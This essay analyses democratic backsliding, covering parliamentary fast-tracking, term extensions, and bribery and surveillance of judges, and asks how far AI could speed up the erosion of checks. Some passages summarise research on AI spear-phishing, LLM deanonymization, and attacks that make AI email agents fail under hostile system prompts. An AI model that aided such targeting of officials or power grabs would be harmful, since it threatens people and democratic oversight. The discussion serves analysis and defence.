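Law and Justice (PiS), a nationalist conservative party, won Poland's presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015, but never the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. The dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal began that October, when the outgoing parliament chose five judges, although two of the seats would not fall vacant until the new parliament was sitting. The Tribunal upheld the other three choices, but President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and the new majority installed its own judges. PiS controlled the Tribunal by the end of 2016, so the judges' nine-year terms had delayed it by only about a year.

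PiS won again in 2019 but lost the Senate, and in October 2023 it lost its majority in the lower house. By then it also controlled public broadcasting and the council that nominates judges, but many ordinary judges, the largest private television news channel and most big cities were still independent. Fixed terms had given the opposition two chances to defeat PiS since the erosion began, and the second could succeed only because elections were still competitive.

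The erosion was fast in Poland even though PiS, unlike Fidesz in Hungary, lacked the supermajority needed to amend the constitution. Rogers, in *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, a report for International IDEA, notes that Poland's democracy score from Freedom House, an American research organization, fell as far between 2015 and 2019 as Hungary's did between 2010 and 2019. PiS did much of its work through ordinary laws, which it hurried through parliament.

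### How parliaments skip steps

Parliamentary rules set how long a bill spends in committee, how long deputies may speak and how much notice they get. A majority can usually change these rules alone, few voters notice, and courts are reluctant to intervene in a parliament's internal business. Rogers argues that this makes procedure especially useful to a governing party that cannot amend the constitution.

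In Hungary in 2013, two deputies proposed a change to the freedom of information law and a day later asked for urgent treatment. Other deputies had three hours to submit amendments, and a committee rejected all of them in under five minutes. Parliament passed the bill less than 48 hours after its introduction. Sri Lanka's parliament took about eight days in 2010 to pass a constitutional amendment that abolished the two-term limit on presidents. In Poland in July 2018, a PiS deputy spoke for seven seconds to present a law on the Supreme Court.

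Governments can also speed up a bill by having individual deputies introduce it, since deputies' bills often need no public consultation or impact assessment. In Poland, such bills made up more than 40 percent of all bills in PiS's first full year in government, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the two previous parliaments. The Polish constitution forbids the urgent procedure for bills on elections and on the structure of public authorities, but the ban does little to slow these bills if another fast route is available.

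Healthy democracies also use fast procedures, and do so increasingly often, so a high share of urgent bills is weak evidence of erosion by itself. The content of the bills matters more. In the first 100 days after Robert Fico returned as Slovakia's prime minister, parliament passed over 72 percent of bills by fast-track. One of these bills abolished the Special Prosecutor's Office, and others made it harder to prosecute crimes for which members of the ruling party were under investigation.

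Rogers recommends barring urgent procedures for laws on courts and oversight bodies, or at least requiring a larger majority for them. Hungary used to require a four-fifths vote to use urgent procedures, but Fidesz abolished that rule soon after taking office. Such a rule therefore has to be in a text that the governing party cannot change alone. Rogers would entrench only the most important rules this way, because a parliament that can hardly change its procedures may be unable to deal with new problems or deliberate obstruction.

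### Ways round the calendar

Governments have also found ways to avoid the longer waits.

| Method | Example | What the government avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a court | Argentina, 1990: from five judges to nine | waiting for vacancies |
| Forcing early retirement | Hungary, 2012: judges' retirement age cut from 70 to 62 | waiting for judges to reach 70 |
| Appointing in the last days of a term | Venezuela, December 2015: 13 supreme court judges | leaving the seats to the next legislature |
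| Dismissing judges outright | El Salvador, 2021: five constitutional judges | waiting for their terms to end |
| Calling a constituent assembly | Ecuador, 2007: the new assembly sidelined Congress | waiting for the next election to Congress |
| Postponing elections | Cameroon, 2024 to 2026: parliament and local councils | facing voters on the original date |

A party that has lost an office can also weaken it before the winner takes over. After the 2018 election in Wisconsin, the Republican legislature met overnight and limited the powers of the incoming Democratic governor and attorney general. In North Carolina in 2016, the legislature used a surprise session to reduce the incoming governor's power to appoint members of the state election board.

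### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's 1983 constitution protected the rotation of presidents with six articles. One barred a president from staying "even for one more day" after five years, and another took citizenship rights away from anyone who promoted re-election. Article 248 required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment and prohibited any change to the rules on rotation. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled that a former president had to wait two full terms before running again. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) describes how these protections fell within about four years.

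Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019, and his party, Nuevas Ideas, won control of the Legislative Assembly in early 2021. On 1 May, in its first session, the new Assembly removed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber and replaced them the same day. Minutes later it replaced the attorney general. Both decisions passed with 64 of 84 votes (Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo, *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*). The UN's expert on judicial independence objected that the Assembly had acted within hours and without due process (OHCHR, 2021).

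The two-legislature rule helps explain why the court was so useful to Bukele. Even if the ban on re-election had been open to amendment, a second legislature could not have ratified the change until May 2024, three months after the presidential election. On 3 September 2021, the new judges made an amendment unnecessary by ruling that the ban applied to the previous president but not to the sitting one. Bukele took six months' leave to satisfy the rules, then won a second term in February 2024.

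The ruling still barred a third consecutive term. On 29 April 2024 the outgoing Assembly voted to let a single legislature both approve and ratify constitutional amendments. The existing rule required the next legislature to ratify them, mainly to give voters a say. But voters had already elected the next Assembly in February, so no election came between the two votes on this change. The new Assembly ratified it on 29 January 2025.

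The new version of Article 248 still prohibited changes to the rules on presidential rotation. Despite this, the Assembly changed them on 31 July 2025 by 57 votes to 3 and ratified the changes the same day. Presidents can now run any number of times, terms last six years instead of five, and there is no runoff. Amnesty International (2025) criticized the removal of the second legislature's vote because it left the public much less time to respond.

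The reform also shortened Bukele's current term by two years, so that the presidential, legislative and municipal elections all take place in 2027, according to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025). Otherwise, the 2027 legislative election would have come midway through his term, and voters could have used it to weaken him without replacing him. The shorter term took away that option, though it looks like a concession.

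Olmedo argues that the July amendment broke a limit the ruling party had itself kept in place six months earlier. But the judges who could have ruled that it did had owed their seats to the same party since 2021. Even a real delay might not have saved the ban, because about 67 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in the president at the time of the July vote, and his party might well have won an election held between the two votes. But that figure may overstate his support, because almost 58 percent also thought that people who criticized him or the government were likely to suffer for it.

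### Term extensions in Zimbabwe and Cameroon

Zimbabwe's President Emmerson Mnangagwa, who took power after a coup in 2017, was due to leave office in 2028 after two elected terms. On 7 July 2026 he signed a constitutional amendment that lengthens presidential terms from five years to seven and moves the next election to 2030 (Human Rights Watch, *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term*, allAfrica, 2026). Parliament will choose the president instead of the voters. The National Assembly approved the final text by 226 votes to 41 and the Senate by 75 to 4. In ZimLive's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026), the lawyer Doug Coltart warns that lawmakers might now be able to keep renewing their own terms by electing a new president. Supporters reply that the two-term limit remains.

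The constitution had two rules that restricted this kind of change. Parliament had to publish the exact terms of an amendment at least ninety days before considering it, as ZimLive's *Man launches fresh Constitutional Court bid to nullify Mnangagwa term extension* (2026) explains. A longer term could not benefit anyone already in office. Opponents argue that parliament broke both rules. They say it added about ten provisions without notice, including one that enlarges the Constitutional Court, which has to decide the case. The government says a memorandum published with the bill left room for additions.

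The opponents' lawyer says parliament simply claims to have overridden the rule about incumbents with the word "notwithstanding" (allAfrica's *Constitutional Court Reserves Judgment in Challenges to Mnangagwa's Term Extension* (2026)). If the judges accept parliament's claim, any majority large enough to amend the constitution could cancel the protection in the same bill that violates it. The court reserved judgment in two cases on 18 November, and two more should return to court in January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Court Challenges Renew Diaspora Scrutiny of the 2030 Amendment* (2026).

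The ninety-day notice period was also less useful than it looks on paper, because objecting to the bill could be dangerous. Human Rights Watch reports that attackers beat and threatened opponents, including at the public hearings.

Cameroon extended the terms of deputies and local councillors, not that of President Paul Biya. Voters last elected both groups in February 2020, for five years. The next elections will take place on 7 February 2027, according to allAfrica's *Paul Biya fixe les élections législatives et municipales au 7 février 2027* (2026). An opposition party has challenged the latest extension for councillors, arguing that Biya's decree applied a law of April 2026 to terms that had already expired (allAfrica's *Mandat prorogé illégalement* (2026)).

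Deputies whose original terms had expired used some of their extra time to change how Cameroon replaces its president. On 4 April 2026, parliament voted 200 to 18 to create a vice president who would automatically succeed Biya, then 93 (Atabong (2026), *Cameroon approves role of vice president to 93-year-old Biya*). Previously, a vacancy led to an interim period and an election (Ndiloseh (2026), *Cameroon’s 2026 Constitutional Amendment*). The amendment therefore removed an election that might have come soon. However, the ruling party won 152 of 180 seats in 2020 and could probably have passed the amendment even if parliamentary elections had been held on time. Biya had still not named a vice president by mid-October (allAfrica (2026), *Six mois après la création d'un poste de vice-président*).

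Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current heads of state changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. More than 85 percent of the presidents seeking to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. This may be because democratic institutions protect term limits, but abolishing a limit can also lower a country's rating. The count of 36 excludes presidents who tried and failed.

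*Autocracy by legal means* (2026), by the international civic alliance CIVICUS, points out that presidents who go through courts and parliaments avoid the penalties that other countries impose after coups. They can also leave opponents very little time to respond. Djibouti's parliament abolished the age limit of 75 for presidents in October 2025, and six months later the 78-year-old incumbent won a sixth term.

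### Do calendars only reward large majorities?

Hungary, El Salvador and Zimbabwe suggest that waiting periods mainly restrain parties that have won less decisively, because in each country the ruling party had enough votes to change the waiting rules themselves. A constitution can try to prevent this by also protecting its amendment rules, but an independent court then has to enforce that protection. El Salvador's Assembly removed that court first, which made every later deadline much easier to avoid.

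Poland is the best evidence on the other side. Without a supermajority, PiS could not lengthen its term, postpone the 2023 election or write its changes into the constitution. It still did a lot of damage in eight years, but the fixed term gave its opponents a lawful way to remove it, and they won the election. Even a ruler with a supermajority may lose time. In El Salvador, more than four years passed between the removal of the judges and the vote for indefinite re-election, although Bukele's opponents were too weak to use those years.

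The same delays also slow a government that wants to repair the damage. Suppose the first government in the nine-seat example stays in power for twelve years and then loses an election. The judges appointed before it took office finish their terms first, so its successor has to replace them before it can replace any of the loyalists. The successor would need another eight to ten years to end the loyalist majority, even if it won every election.

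Donald Tusk's government in Poland faced a similar problem with the presidency after 2023. Its coalition lacked the three fifths of the lower house needed to override a presidential veto. Duda, an ally of PiS, stayed in office until August 2025, and voters then elected another president backed by PiS. Hungary's new government could avoid such delays because it had two thirds of the seats.

One compromise is to let a majority change terms and court sizes, but delay the changes until after the next election. A party that enlarged a court could not be sure of filling the new seats, so it would have less reason to do it for partisan gain. Rogers similarly proposes separating those who make a decision from those who benefit from it, and Zimbabwe's rule on incumbents has the same aim. The delay would be a heavy burden on a reforming government, which would have to work with its predecessor's judges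 for a whole term and then win again before it could replace them.

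## Pressure on individual judges, legislators and election officials

A ruler can try to change how a judge votes instead of waiting for the judge's term to end. Institutions act through a small number of people, and often only a few of them hold the deciding votes. Three judges are a majority on a court of five, and in July 1930 eight deputies could have saved Brüning's decree by changing sides. Hitler's government frightened deputies before the vote on the Enabling Act. Bribes, threats and blackmail leave people in their posts, so an institution can look intact from outside after it has stopped working as a check.

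### What Montesinos paid

The most detailed record of such pressure comes from Peru. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the intelligence service for Fujimori, who had closed Congress in 1992. Montesinos demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed people taking the money, so he had proof against anyone who later turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out how much he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was a third term for Fujimori.

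| Who took the money | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on the higher courts | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000, a rough guess |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

Montesinos did not need to bribe every legislator and judge. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties, two more than he needed, so that none of them could demand more money by threatening to leave. He paid another five to stay in their own parties as informants. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. He also paid members of the National Elections Board, which let Fujimori run again despite the constitution's term limit. One board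 member negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter.

McMillan and Zoido give two main reasons why television owners cost so much more to bribe than judges or legislators. A corrupt judge or legislator was easy to replace with another, but a single widely watched channel could expose the government even if Montesinos had bought all the others. Television also tells citizens about an abuse and lets each of them know that the others have heard, so they can expect others to join them if they protest. Singh's theory of coups similarly explains why officers watch for public signals. The owners' wealth may explain part of the difference, though their channels were heavily in debt.

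They conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, but their first reason partly undermines that conclusion. If judges took small bribes because many were for sale, the size of the bribes shows how easily Montesinos could find another judge, and is weak evidence of how much an honest court would have hurt him. He also needed judges in order to control television. When Baruch Ivcher's channel investigated Montesinos in 1997, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. Ivcher later said he had refused a $19 million bribe.

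Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it broadcast a stolen tape of him paying congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. The other channels then showed it, and the government fell.

### Threats, charges and spying

Montesinos also used blackmail. His agents hid cameras in a brothel and filmed people he wanted to control. In March 2024 six judges of Pakistan's Islamabad High Court described similar methods in a letter to the council that disciplines judges, accusing the country's intelligence service, the ISI, of interfering in cases. According to the newspaper Dawn, they wrote that armed men claiming to belong to the ISI had abducted a judge's brother-in-law, given him electric shocks and forced him to record false allegations. They wrote that another judge had found hidden cameras in his drawing room and bedroom,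 with private videos of his family stored on the equipment. The judges also alleged that officials had examined a colleague's tax records to get the ruling they wanted.

At least four of the six have since left the court. In December 2025 Pakistan's president approved the removal of Tariq Mehmood Jahangiri because the court had found he had no valid law degree (JURIST, *High Court removes justice over invalid law degree in unprecedented ruling*). The judicial appointments commission transferred three others to different cities in April 2026. One of them, Mohsin Akhtar Kayani, fell from second in seniority in Islamabad to twelfth in Lahore and resigned in October (Stephen N R, 2026, *Pakistan judge quits over growing ‘executive interference’*).

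Jahangiri's removal shows why selective prosecution, in which the authorities pursue opponents for conduct they overlook in others, is hard to prove. The court gave 116 pages of reasons, according to Dawn's *Tariq Jahangiri’s appointment annulled* (2026), and it may well be right about the degree, but a true charge can still be selective. Outsiders would need to know how often anyone checks the degrees of judges who have not criticized the intelligence services. The same problem arises with the charges against İmamoğlu in Turkey.

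In Poland the target was the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Krzysztof Brejza, who ran it, said that his phone had been hacked 33 times, according to DW. Amnesty International's *Use of Pegasus spyware to hack politicians highlights threat to civil society* (2022) confirmed the use of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The Record's *Polish Senate investigation recommends potential criminal charges for politicians* reports that a Senate commission concluded the hacking had made the election unfair. PiS's opponents controlled the Senate by then, so the commission was not a neutral judge, and nobody has measured how many votes the spying changed. The prosecutor general later told parliament that three agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Gera's *Poland’s prosecutor general says previous government used spyware against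 hundreds of people* reports that they included elected officials, but the prosecutor general's office kept the names confidential, so the total does not show how many were political targets.

Threats can also come from private citizens. In the United States, serious security incidents involving federal judges rose by 57 percent in the year to September 2025, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). One judge received more than 700 threatening calls after hearing an immigration case. A litigant murdered another judge's son in 2020, and she said that President Trump's attacks on judges had made her more worried about judges' safety than she was just after the murder.

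Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026) draws on interviews with 34 federal judges. One judge spent nearly an hour considering a different ruling out of fear for the judge's family, then ruled as the law required. This is weak evidence that other judges resist such pressure, because a judge who had given in would have little reason to tell an interviewer.

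### How pressure on one judge adds up

The table gives a ruler's chance of securing a majority on a court if each judge gives in to pressure with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Judges on the court | Each yields with probability 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 68% |
| 9 | 2% | 27% | 73% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 21% | 79% |

If nine judges decide independently, doubling each judge's probability of giving in to pressure from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance that a majority gives in from about 2 percent to 27 percent. Modestly more effective pressure can therefore make a large difference to the outcome, at least while most judges would resist.

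Erosion makes pressure much more effective. If three of the nine judges are already loyal, the ruler needs only two of the other six for a majority. The chance of getting them is 34 percent if each judge yields independently with probability 0.2, and 77 percent if the probability is 0.4. A government that has lawfully filled a few seats may therefore be able to win a majority through pressure, without waiting to fill more.

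Real judges do not decide independently. If all nine react to a threat in the same way, the chance that they all yield is 20 percent at the lower probability, ten times the figure in the table. But a threat that becomes public can unite a court so that almost none of its judges yield.

### What AI systems can already do

Pressuring individual officials has always required labor. If an investigator needs 40 hours to compile a file on one official, files on 200 senior judges, legislators and election officials would occupy four investigators for a year, a number almost any intelligence service could spare. Files on 20,000 lower judges and local election workers would occupy 400 investigators for a year. Automation would therefore add little to a ruler's power over senior officials, whom the state can already watch, but could extend the same scrutiny to thousands of people below them.

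Some of the abilities needed to put pressure on individual officials already exist. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News. A high share of the system's matches were correct, and it did work that would take a human investigator hours. A judge who comments on politics under a false name can no longer assume that identifying them would take too much work.

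Automated files also contain mistakes. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI and security, describes a system that collected email addresses with 95.9 percent accuracy but phone numbers with only 71.4 percent. These errors matter less to someone who only wants to frighten an official than to a prosecutor who has to persuade an independent court.

AI can also write the messages used to approach officials. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in a study of 9,000 people at a large university, deceptive emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written messages realistic and were less suspicious of the more personalized ones. That experiment measured impressions of emails, and persuading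 someone to open a message is much easier than persuading a judge to change a ruling.

The following uses of AI are projections. A system with access to tax, property and company records might find minor offenses that investigators would have missed, which would let prosecutors charge almost any official they chose. They would still need a court willing to convict. AI could also fabricate compromising recordings, but a ruler with a loyal court may not need a convincing forgery. In 2015, Venezuelan judges suspended deputies over a recording whose voices nobody had verified. An independent court could have experts examine such a recording.

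With automation, a ruler might also need fewer people to pressure officials. Montesinos's network had more than 1,400 members, any of whom could have exposed it, and someone stole the tape that brought him down. A small team with good software would have fewer potential defectors, though its computers would also keep records that could expose it.

### Why pressure can fail

Threats and surveillance leave evidence. Researchers found traces of Pegasus on phones, and the Pakistani judge discovered the cameras in his home during routine maintenance. But the evidence often comes too late or doesn't identify who was responsible. Brejza learned of the hacking two years after the election, and Polish prosecutors built cases against officials only after PiS had lost power. In Pakistan, the judges wrote that nobody had determined who installed the cameras.

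Pressure can also provoke defiance. The six judges who protested in Islamabad were a majority of their court, which had eight members according to Dawn's *Over 300 lawyers call on SC to take notice under Article 184(3)*. Their protest made the methods of pressure public but did not protect their seats. IANS's *Pakistan's top courts under executive control after 26th, 27th amendments* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Commission of Jurists concluded that two constitutional amendments had put the country's highest courts under executive control. A government that controls appointments and transfers can move judges who resist pressure.

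Forgeries may weaken real blackmail, because a victim can call a genuine recording a fake. Kouri, the congressman on the Peruvian tape, claimed on television that the money was a personal loan, and hardly anyone believed him. Today he could say the video was computer-generated. The same excuse would help Montesinos, however, so forgeries would protect corrupt rulers from exposure as well as their targets from blackmail.

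Officials can use AI to screen their messages, but a court's protection could then depend on whoever configures its software. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that between 9 and 20 percent of people fall for deceptive emails in simulations. The AI email agents tested in the paper could fail more than 97 percent of the time under the worst instructions the researchers could devise, though that is not a typical failure rate.

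### Protecting office-holders

Larger panels make a majority harder to obtain, as the table shows, but only if each judge is more likely to resist than to yield. If each judge has a 0.6 probability of yielding, a court of 15 is easier to control than a court of five. Enlarging a court also creates vacancies that the government may get to fill. In lower courts, where one judge may decide alone, random assignment of cases probably matters more than panel size. Montesinos had some power to send sensitive cases to friendly judges.

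When judges deliberate in secret, a ruler who has bribed or threatened one of them has a harder time checking whether that judge voted as promised. Peru went further in its terrorism trials and hooded the judges to protect them from reprisals. But secrecy also keeps the public from learning who made a bad decision, and spyware can breach it. Attackers infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament, while he sat on the committee investigating Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* found that the attackers could have had access to the committee's confidential deliberations.

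Personal security means guards, safer homes and less personal information online. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, has too little staff and money, according to NYU School of Law's description of the study of 34 judges. The service is part of the Justice Department, so these judges depend for their safety on the executive branch, which they may have to rule against. CREW's *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions* (2026) asks Congress and the judiciary to consider structural reforms.

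Secure tenure protects judges from the threat of dismissal. By 1997, 73 percent of Peru's judges held provisional posts, and they were easier to influence because the government could dismiss them. The cases in Islamabad suggest that tenure should also cover a judge's court and rank, since a transfer can end a judge's influence without ending the appointment. But tenure also protects corrupt judges. Alejandro Toledo, a later president of Peru, said in 2004 that the independence of the courts had prevented him from removing judges left over from Montesinos's time.

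An independent prosecutor could act against such judges without giving the president power over other judges, and could investigate threats while the government behind them is still in office. McMillan and Zoido suggest offering insiders immunity and cash rewards for exposing a corrupt network. Such an offer is credible only if the ruler does not control the prosecutor who makes it. But a legislature can take away the prosecutor's independence or abolish the office, as happened in Slovakia under Fico.

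## How far AI could shorten the erosion stage

In the erosion stage, a ruler needs skilled people for many tasks, such as compiling files on officials, drafting laws, finding legal grounds for dismissals and preparing prosecutions. AI could do much of this far faster. But the ruler may still lack the votes to pass the laws, or may have to wait three years for a judge's term to end.

### How AI could help a ruler weaken checks

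Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to outperform human experts would make backsliding easier even if no army used it. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labor would let a ruler watch many more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. Software built to obey the ruler could also replace officials who might delay an order, refuse it or report it to a journalist.

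With exclusive access to the best AI systems, a ruler would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists and lawyers. The systems could plan campaigns, form alliances, search the constitution for loopholes and help dismantle checks in ways the ruler could plausibly explain away. They could also spread disinformation or convince opponents that resistance was hopeless.

AI could also raise the risk without anyone planning it. Mass unemployment, rivalry between states and new disputes, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, could cause the kind of upheaval that researchers have linked to coups and backsliding. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would, like some oil states, depend less on taxing its citizens and so have less reason to keep them prosperous.

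Davidson and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms in a fictional scenario. A head of state, citing national security, puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and gains sole access to an AI workforce with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslide victories. He uses the AI workforce to watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, which investigators blame on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. By the end he can replace the legislature with a body of his own, and hardly anyone can resist.

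Parts of this scenario have precedents. South Korean judges, for example, found that Yoon had tried to provoke North Korea to create the conditions for martial law. The landslides go well beyond the current evidence on AI persuasion, in which a model small enough to run on a laptop was almost as persuasive as the best one. The scenario also gives little detail on its most important step, in which the ruler gets exclusive access to AI systems. A legislature would normally have to fund the new agency, and AI companies would have to give up their systems or lose a fight in court. If those bodies refused, the ruler would never get exclusive access.

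### Checks built for human speed

Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's two co-authors, makes a more general argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Courts, legislatures and social norms developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed, and they may not restrain someone with millions of fast AI workers. Even if almost everyone opposes a concentration of power, they may not understand what is happening in time or be able to respond quickly enough.

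Fixed schedules make the problem worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that speeding up technology but not human institutions has the same effect as slowing the institutions down. It compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The argument is most convincing for checks that operate after the government has acted. A judge can stop an unlawful program only if someone sues and obtains an order before the program is complete. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn that AI systems acting quickly and together could finish such a program before a court can intervene. Victims could then only seek a remedy, which is hard to get from the US federal government. Turkey's government did something similar without AI in 2016,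 when it dismissed more than 100,000 people in under five months.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) focuses more on control inside the government. The US president formally directs nearly three million employees but can closely follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Officials decide the rest, and some ignore or slow down instructions they dislike. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies could run every memo and draft rule through it, and it could supply a "presidential" opinion on issues the president had never considered, such as wetland permits or organic labels. The president would only have to check a few of its decisions occasionally to keep it accurate.

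He describes four other mechanisms that would expand what a president can do:

- AI-driven threats could justify emergency powers that never lapse.
- Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone.
- Government messages could drown out other voices.
- Military and cyber operations could be too fast and too secret for Congress to oversee.

A ruler who could detect every violation of the law could still prosecute only opponents, which is the kind of selective enforcement that worries Davidson and colleagues. Enforcing every law against everyone would be less useful for weakening checks, because it would also punish the ruler's own supporters.

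Defenders of strong presidential control can reply that voters elect the president, not the civil service, so an obedient bureaucracy is more democratic. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a more capable executive has real benefits. But disobedient officials also help outside checks work. Congress and the public learned of the torture at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up, and AI systems built to protect government secrets would not do that by default. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, adds that a model centered on the Oval Office could change how the government keeps records.

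### Labor, consent and the calendar

How much time AI would save depends on what is holding up each step of the erosion.

| What limits the step | Examples | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | drafting laws, reviewing files, listing officials to dismiss | it could do most of the work |
| Consent | a vote in parliament, a referendum, a court's approval, an official's cooperation | it could help persuade, pressure or replace some of the people |
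| Calendar | a judge's term, an election date, a notice period | very little, unless the ruler finds a way around the rule |

Suppose a ruler needs 60 months to capture the main checks: 24 months of labor, 18 months of winning consent and 18 months of waiting for fixed dates. The next table uses these invented numbers to compare possible effects of AI.

| Effect of AI | Labor | Consent | Calendar | Total months |
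|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 | 18 | 60 |
| Labor falls by 90% | 2.4 | 18 | 18 | 38.4 |
| Labor falls by 90%, consent by a third | 2.4 | 12 | 18 | 32.4 |
| The same, and the ruler avoids half the waiting | 2.4 | 12 | 9 | 23.4 |

In the third row, the erosion takes about 32 months, and more than half of that is waiting. Using better software to remove the remaining labor would save only another 2.4 months.

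Shortening the erosion stage from 60 months to 32 could still matter a great deal. If elections take place every four years and the ruler starts just after one, a 60-month plan requires winning the next election, while a 32-month plan finishes 16 months before it. A ruler with a 60 percent chance of re-election would avoid a 40 percent risk of losing office before the plan is complete, provided that no step depends on the election itself.

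The example probably overstates the saving, for two reasons. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a government can draft laws while it waits for a vacancy. If half the labor takes place during the waiting periods, the plan takes 48 months without AI and about 31 with it. Labor was also rarely the main obstacle in the historical cases. Hungary's parliament passed a change to the freedom of information law in under 48 hours, and El Salvador's Assembly removed five judges in its first session. Both governments had to win votes first, and Bukele then spent years getting around rules on timing. If the 60 months were instead made up of 6 months of labor, 27 of consent and 27 of waiting, the same improvements would shorten the plan only to about 46 months.

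A ruler can replace steps that need other people's consent with steps that AI can speed up. Emergency powers let a ruler issue a decree, which only has to be drafted, instead of waiting for a vote in parliament. Software that carries out orders can do an official's work without the official's consent, using only computing power. AI could save far more time this way than by writing bills faster, although someone usually has to approve the emergency or the purchase of the software.

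### Drafting and repealing rules

The best evidence on labor comes from US federal agencies, which are using AI to write and repeal regulations. These projects show how fast a government can work with AI, but they don't show that the government is eroding democracy, because rules about pipelines or mortgages are not checks on the president.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Writing a complex rule can otherwise take months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used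 AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

The department said its reason was speed. Its *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) says it uses AI for transportation safety and efficiency. Some employees thought the plan was reckless, and one recalled that the document produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

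The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office set up under President Trump, planned to use an AI tool to scan about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to delete half of them by January 2026, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. The Daily Beast reported that DOGE claimed a 93 percent saving in working hours in its slides, but found no clear basis for the figure.

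According to the department's documents, released in May, the aim is to remove provisions that go beyond what Congress has legislated (HUD (2026)). The tool recommends whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule, then lawyers review the recommendation and staff decide (FedScoop). It also sorts public comments on a proposal and can email a draft of the final rule within minutes.

Actual repeals seem to be much slower. The administration's July 2026 plan targets 702 rules, and the stated reason is projected savings of $1.5 trillion (Revell (2026), *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). That is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 that DOGE wanted to delete, though the two counts may use different units.

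Human review is one likely reason for the gap. Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can check its output. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant decision may take as long as doing the research from scratch. Suppose AI does 85 percent of the work, and reviewing its output takes 30 percent of the original labor time. People would still do the other 15 percent as well as the review, so labor would fall by 55 percent instead of 85. In the 60-month example, 24 months of labor would fall to about 11 instead of 3.6.

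An agency can skip the review, but a court may then strike down the rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned of this risk. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI will make decisions harder to explain and defend. However, courts provide this protection only if judges are independent. Once a ruler controls the courts, careless rules survive and nobody has to check them, so AI may save the most labor after much of the erosion has happened.

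### Screening and watching people

There is less evidence of governments using AI to screen officials. Rozenshtein reports that in early 2025 DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. After a later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was critical to their agency's mission. He argues that the same technology could detect dissent or disloyalty, but gives no evidence that DOGE used it that way.

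Governments have used AI much more widely to watch the public. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, mainly from material they collected in summer 2025.

| System | Where | Purpose | Findings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety license plate cameras | United States | policing | in over 6,000 cities; police often log vague reasons for searches | expanding |
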